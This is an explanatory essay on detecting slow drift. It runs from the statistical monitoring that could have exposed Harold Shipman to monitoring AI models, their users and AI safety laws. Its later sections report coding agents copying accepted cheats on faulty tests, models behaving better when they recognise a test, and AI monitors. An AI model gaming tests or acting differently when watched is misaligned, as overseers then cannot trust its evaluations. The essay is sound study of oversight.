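Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government, counted the death certificates that Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his surgery. He used the certificates of other local doctors to estimate how many to expect. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) report in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that by 1998 Shipman had signed 175 more certificates than expected for women aged 65 and over, and 49 more for men of that age. The Inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that many victims in this age group. The count could not show which patients Shipman had murdered, so the Inquiry still had to examine the deaths individually.

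In 2003 David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a version of the risk-adjusted CUSUM to Shipman's record and found that it could have detected him at the end of 1985. The following month Shipman killed the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims. On that count, 196 people died after the chart would have signalled. Ritchie, reviewing a later book by Spiegelhalter, writes that the model would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives. Both figures assume that somebody would have investigated promptly and believed the result.

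The 1985 date was also only theoretical, because nobody had figures for each doctor's death rate at the time. The Inquiry commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to find out whether routine monitoring was possible. They linked deaths in the national register from 1993 to 1999 with doctors' lists of patients (Digital Health, *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work*, 2003). *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) presents the resulting charts for 1,009 family doctors in five areas, including Shipman.

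4NI's *Statistical system could expose a new Shipman* (2003) reports that a running total of deaths could have exposed Shipman as early as 1997. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which later examined the deaths of babies at an English hospital, puts the signal about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, which would be the autumn of 1996. Shipman killed about 55 people in 1997 and 1998, so even an alarm this late could have saved many of them.

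The Imperial College system would have signalled more than ten years later than Spiegelhalter's chart, mainly because its data began in 1993. It also had to monitor a thousand doctors at once, whose patients' death rates differed more than 30-fold even after adjusting for age. The researchers therefore allowed for large differences between innocent doctors and chose limits that accounted for the number of charts.

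### The other doctors on the list

At the stricter of two settings, designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations, 12 doctors crossed the limit, including Shipman. At the looser setting, for a rise of two, 33 did. Aylin and colleagues had designed the looser limit for 97% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, but thought most of the extra alarms probably came from poor data or from doctors who looked after nursing homes or hospices. A running total can flag such doctors because it accumulates any lasting excess of deaths, even one with an innocent cause.

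If doctors across England and Wales had crossed the limits at the same rates, the stricter setting would have flagged about 290 innocent doctors over seven years, and the looser one more than 850.

The health authorities had to investigate the 11 others on the shorter list. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes how the five who worked in West Sussex were cleared. Each doctor's patients had died at between 1.45 and 2.39 times the rate expected for their age and sex. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. The rates were probably high because the five had many patients in nursing homes, where more than a third of the deaths took place.

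Billett and colleagues found the work slow and expensive, and it left some doubt. In 39 of the 153 cases, neither reviewer would have issued a death certificate based on the notes, a result they attributed to poor records. Deaths in nursing homes also leave some doubt, because care there can be bad. Without knowing how many deaths to expect among residents, investigators may accept "nursing home" as an explanation for deaths that somebody should have prevented.

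### What the chart needs

The baseline has to come from before the drift, or from somewhere the drift has not reached. Shipman began killing early in his career as a family doctor, so a baseline drawn from his own early years would have included some murders in the expected number of deaths. The analysts avoided this by comparing him with other doctors. That works only if the others are not getting worse too, since no one would have stood out if every doctor in the district had grown careless at the same pace.

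Monitoring also needs an outcome that people can count and attribute to somebody. Deaths are about the easiest outcome to count, but England had not linked them to individual doctors. Changes to the health service then made this harder, because patients began to register with a practice instead of a particular doctor. On Shipman's list, ten extra deaths a year amounted to 1.7 standard deviations. In a practice of seven doctors whose lists are equal and vary independently, the standard deviation is √7, or about 2.6, times as large, so ten extra deaths caused by one doctor would amount to only 0.64 standard deviations. The example chart would then take 13 years to signal instead of four. A murderer who knew about the chart could also move to a new practice before it signalled.

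Finally, someone must have a duty to investigate each alarm. Spiegelhalter and Best see the charts as a way to screen doctors, and want any signal to lead to a cautious investigation in several stages. Rasmussen et al. suggest comparing groups of patients before and after the alarm to find where the change occurred. The statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry acknowledges that the signal alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. According to Bridgehead Communications, Spiegelhalter has since helped lead the development of a compulsory signal system for maternity services in England.

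In March 1998 the coroner and the police had a figure for deaths among Shipman's patients that was almost as informative as a chart of the running total would have been. Neither had to explain the figure before closing the case. The coroner accepted that Shipman kept his patients out of hospital and visited them without appointments, but did not ask whether this could explain so many deaths.

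## How monitoring could detect slow change in AI systems and their users

Statisticians used a running total to chart the deaths of Shipman's patients, which were easy to count because each death was certified. Researchers have no such record of a chatbot becoming slightly more flattering or its user slightly less sceptical. To chart these changes in the same way, they first need something they can measure consistently from year to year, which is difficult when the models, their users and the people judging them may all be changing at once.

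### Old questions, old models and old answers

The simplest method is to ask every version of a model the same set of questions. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts contains a false claim, and testers count how often the model agrees with it. The first version agrees 5% of the time, and the rate rises by one percentage point with each later version. The margin of error for a comparison between two versions is about two points, so a developer who compares each version only with the one before will find no clear difference. But the fourth version, at 8%, differs clearly from the first.

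Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes comparisons across model generations. It timed how long its testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But testers' skills can change between tests, unlike a fixed set of questions. If the testers had become more skilled, the safeguards improved by more than the figure suggests.

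Fixed test questions can only detect problems that their writers thought of. OpenAI's required tests missed the flattering update of April 2025 because none of them measured sycophancy. To catch problems nobody anticipated, a developer can archive old models and have judges compare their answers with a new model's, without telling the judges which is which. OpenAI made a comparison of this general kind when clinicians reviewed answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The developer has to keep the old model working, and judges may recognize it by its outdated facts. Judges also apply their current standards to both models, so if they no longer mind flattery, they will not mark either model down for it.

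Researchers can check whether judges' standards have changed by including the same old answers, called anchors, in every round. Suppose the anchors average 6 out of 10 for harmfulness in the first year and 5 in the third, while each year's new answers average 4. The judges have become a point more lenient, so the new answers have probably become about a point more harmful. The independent ratings in the experiment with threatening faces served a similar purpose. Anchors fail if judges remember them or have become more lenient about only some kinds of answer. An archived AI model could judge the answers instead. Its standards would not change, but it would keep its blind spots and might misread kinds of answer that appeared after its training.

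### Following users for years

Researchers could learn how assistants affect people by randomly assigning some people to use one and others to go without, then testing both groups for years on tasks they do alone. Existing trials are much shorter. Li and colleagues describe a three-week study in which repeated use of sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with offline social life. They also report that a four-week chatbot trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found no significant effects from the conditions it randomly assigned, such as the type of conversation.

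Suppose an assistant lowers its users' unaided performance by a tenth of a standard deviation a year. After one year, the average user would do better than 46% of the people without AI, instead of 50%. No user could feel such a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need this many people in each group:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

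The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Testing everyone at the start as well reduces the number of people needed. If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, the researchers need 1 − 0.7², or 51%, as many.

| Length of study | Difference in standard deviations | People per group, tested only at the end | People per group, also tested at the start |
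|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.025 | 25,100 | 12,800 |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 |
| 12 months | 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 24 months | 0.2 | 390 | 200 |
| 36 months | 0.3 | 170 | 90 |

Doubling the length of a study cuts the number of people needed to detect a drift by three-quarters, so lengthening a study helps more than enlarging its sample by the same factor. Experiments lasting a few weeks can therefore easily miss a drift that would matter over a decade.

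Real studies would need more people than this. If a third of the group without AI started using it anyway, the average difference would shrink by a third, and the researchers would need 2.25 times as many people. For the one-year study with a starting test, that means 1,800 in each group. If a quarter of recruits dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 2,400 for each group, or 4,800 in all. They may also struggle to find people willing to give up AI for years, and those who agree may be unusual.

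Even a study of that size could mislead. An average decline of a tenth of a standard deviation could mean that every user declined slightly, or that a tenth of users declined by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. If people without AI picked up lower standards of evidence from relatives who use it, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest they might, both groups would decline and the comparison would understate the harm. Developers would probably replace the assistant several times during the study. Researchers who want to know how the assistant affected people may also have to read their private conversations, so Li and colleagues want such studies to get consent, collect as little data as possible, and delete it after a limited time.

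### Limits and yes-or-no questions

A measurement is more useful if someone has decided in advance what result would be alarming. Researchers already do this when they preregister an experiment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study of cheating among AI agents, Vaid (2026) fixed the sample size, main outcome and predicted range before each experiment, and dated and explained any later amendment. A developer could likewise set a limit for its frozen test, such as three points above the first version's score.

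Written limits fail when the people they bind can explain them away, as NASA's engineers did with their limit for O-ring damage. An outside body could control the limit and decide whether to accept reasons for exceeding it.

Users can also set limits for themselves. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps rephrasing the same question to a chatbot should stop and ask for alternatives. They also suggest a minimum delay before any high-stakes decision. People could follow such rules without having to notice that their judgement was changing, but they would have to remember the rules when the chatbot seemed most convincing.

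A yes-or-no indicator may be clearer to the public than a trend, as it was in the charts of the freezing lake. A government could report each year whether a person had read every refused benefit claim before the refusal took effect. If software took over 2% of refusals, a report that people had read 98% of them would sound reassuring, but the yes-or-no answer would have changed to "no". OpenAI's rating of Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity was a similar signal, since the model had crossed a line that the company had described in advance. Once the answer has changed, the indicator shows little about further change, because the answer is "no" whether software handles 2% of refusals or 90%. Officials could also keep the answer at "yes" by counting a glance as reading.

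### Worn-out tests

A test of ability stops being useful for tracking change once models get nearly everything right, or once its questions appear in training data. At the past year's pace, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would reach 100% within two years. When testers replace a test with a harder one, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

When testers replace an old test with a new one, they can keep the scores comparable by running both on the same models for a while and working out how to convert one score into the other. Each conversion adds some error. If the typical error is one point and the errors are independent, nine replacements produce a typical error of three points (√9). If every new test is a point easier than the testers think, the errors add up to nine points after nine replacements, and the measure itself has drifted. Keeping the questions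 secret makes a test last longer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Then:

measured misbehaviour = real misbehaviour × (1 − share of tests recognized)

If a model misbehaves in 10% of cases but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 10% of tests, testers will measure a 9% rate of misbehavior. If a later model misbehaves in 16% of cases but recognizes half the tests, they will measure 8% and report a slight improvement. Tests that reuse the same questions are especially vulnerable because the questions become more familiar over time. Comparing test results with samples of ordinary use would help, and Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations shows that a developer can do this without having people read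 users' messages.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for the AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### When the watchers drift

Many developers now use AI models to monitor other AI models, so it matters whether a model's standards loosen when it sees others break a rule. Vaid ran 17 experiments on coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, along with instructions to report the fault rather than write code just to pass the test.

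Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. With a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unmarked, and 82% if it had already been marked as accepted.

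This resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings, where each approval became a precedent for the next, but the agents needed only one example. Approval may not fully explain their behavior, because the accepted cheat also showed them a method that worked, and many agents copied cheats that the record had marked as rejected.

The effect varied between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In a later experiment, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after a single accepted cheat, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

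However, these agents were doing the work, not monitoring it. When Vaid had an AI model review the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, though 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. The study therefore does not show that AI monitors lower their standards, but Vaid did not test whether the reviewer would have stayed as strict after seeing other reviewers approve cheats.

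The experiments suggest that a monitor might be less likely to drift if it started afresh on each case with a fixed written standard. On a second problem, with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A monitor that started afresh would have no memory of earlier cases, so something else would have to keep a running total across them.

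Improving even a simple monitoring program can distort the trend it measures. Vaid used a program to flag possible cheating. In the first experiment only 78% of its flags were correct, but after a revision nearly all were. For every 78 real cases of cheating, the program would have raised 100 flags before the revision and about 78 afterwards, so cheating would have appeared to fall by 22% with no change in behaviour. Vaid avoided this by having separate AI readers confirm each flag without knowing which condition the agent was in.

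### Laws about single incidents

Two American state laws require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk.

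Slow harm does not fit these rules. In both states, a report must give the date of the incident, but a teacher whose pupils have, over three years, been losing the habit of checking facts has no date to enter. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". Harm from an assistant that slightly worsened the judgement of ten million people would not meet that definition, however large the total.

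The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition, which also limits which whistleblowers the Act protects. It covers employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act itself. An employee worried about a slow change might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

Some of the rules produce regular information. Large developers must send state officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these summaries are confidential. California will also publish a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The yearly summaries will combine the figures and leave out names, so readers will not be able to tell whether a particular company is getting worse. A rise in reported incidents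 could also mean only that companies had become more willing to report them.

California and Illinois require large developers to publish a reason for any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. The rule covers each change separately, not how far a framework has moved from its first version. New York's regulator may be better able to track trends. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could perhaps ask developers for the results of the same tests every year.

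### Whether Illinois's audits could show a trend

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this the first such requirement in any American state. The requirement applies to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, explain any material departures, assess its internal controls and describe the methods of the audit.

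Nothing in that list requires a comparison with the previous year. A developer could hire a different auditor each year, and each could use different methods. It could also loosen its framework and then comply fully with the looser version.

The Act preserves the records needed to compare audits over time. Developers must keep the full audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, and publish redacted copies. Auditors can see the unredacted versions of anything published under the Act, which appears to include earlier audits. An auditor in 2030 could read the full reports for 2028 and 2029 and compare them, if the developer's instructions or professional standards called for it. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", so auditors could agree to repeat certain measurements every year without a new law. The state can also use its yearly report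 to recommend changes to the Act, which could include a modest requirement to compare each audit with the first.

Outsiders would have a harder time detecting slow change, because developers can redact trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full reports. If a company redacted a test result in 2028 and published it in 2029, outsiders could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The audits also concern catastrophic risks, so a series of them would reveal little about flattery or users' declining skills.

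### After the alarm

Even if all this monitoring worked, it might change little, because detecting a harm does not oblige anyone to act on it, as the Shipman case showed. Illinois and New York can fine a large developer for failing to report an incident, making false statements or breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough for the law to apply, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A result that gets slightly worse every year is not in itself a violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to ensure safety.

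Publishing a trend lets customers, journalists and voters respond to it. But this relies on public disapproval again, and a chart may not alarm people who weren't alarmed by the change itself.

A law could instead require a developer to respond when a measurement crosses the limit by investigating, publishing the cause, and either reversing the whole change since the baseline or persuading an outside body to accept it. An automatic pause would be stronger, but some alarms will be false, and a mistaken pause could be expensive. Companies facing that risk would have good reason to lobby for limits so loose that no measurement ever crossed them.
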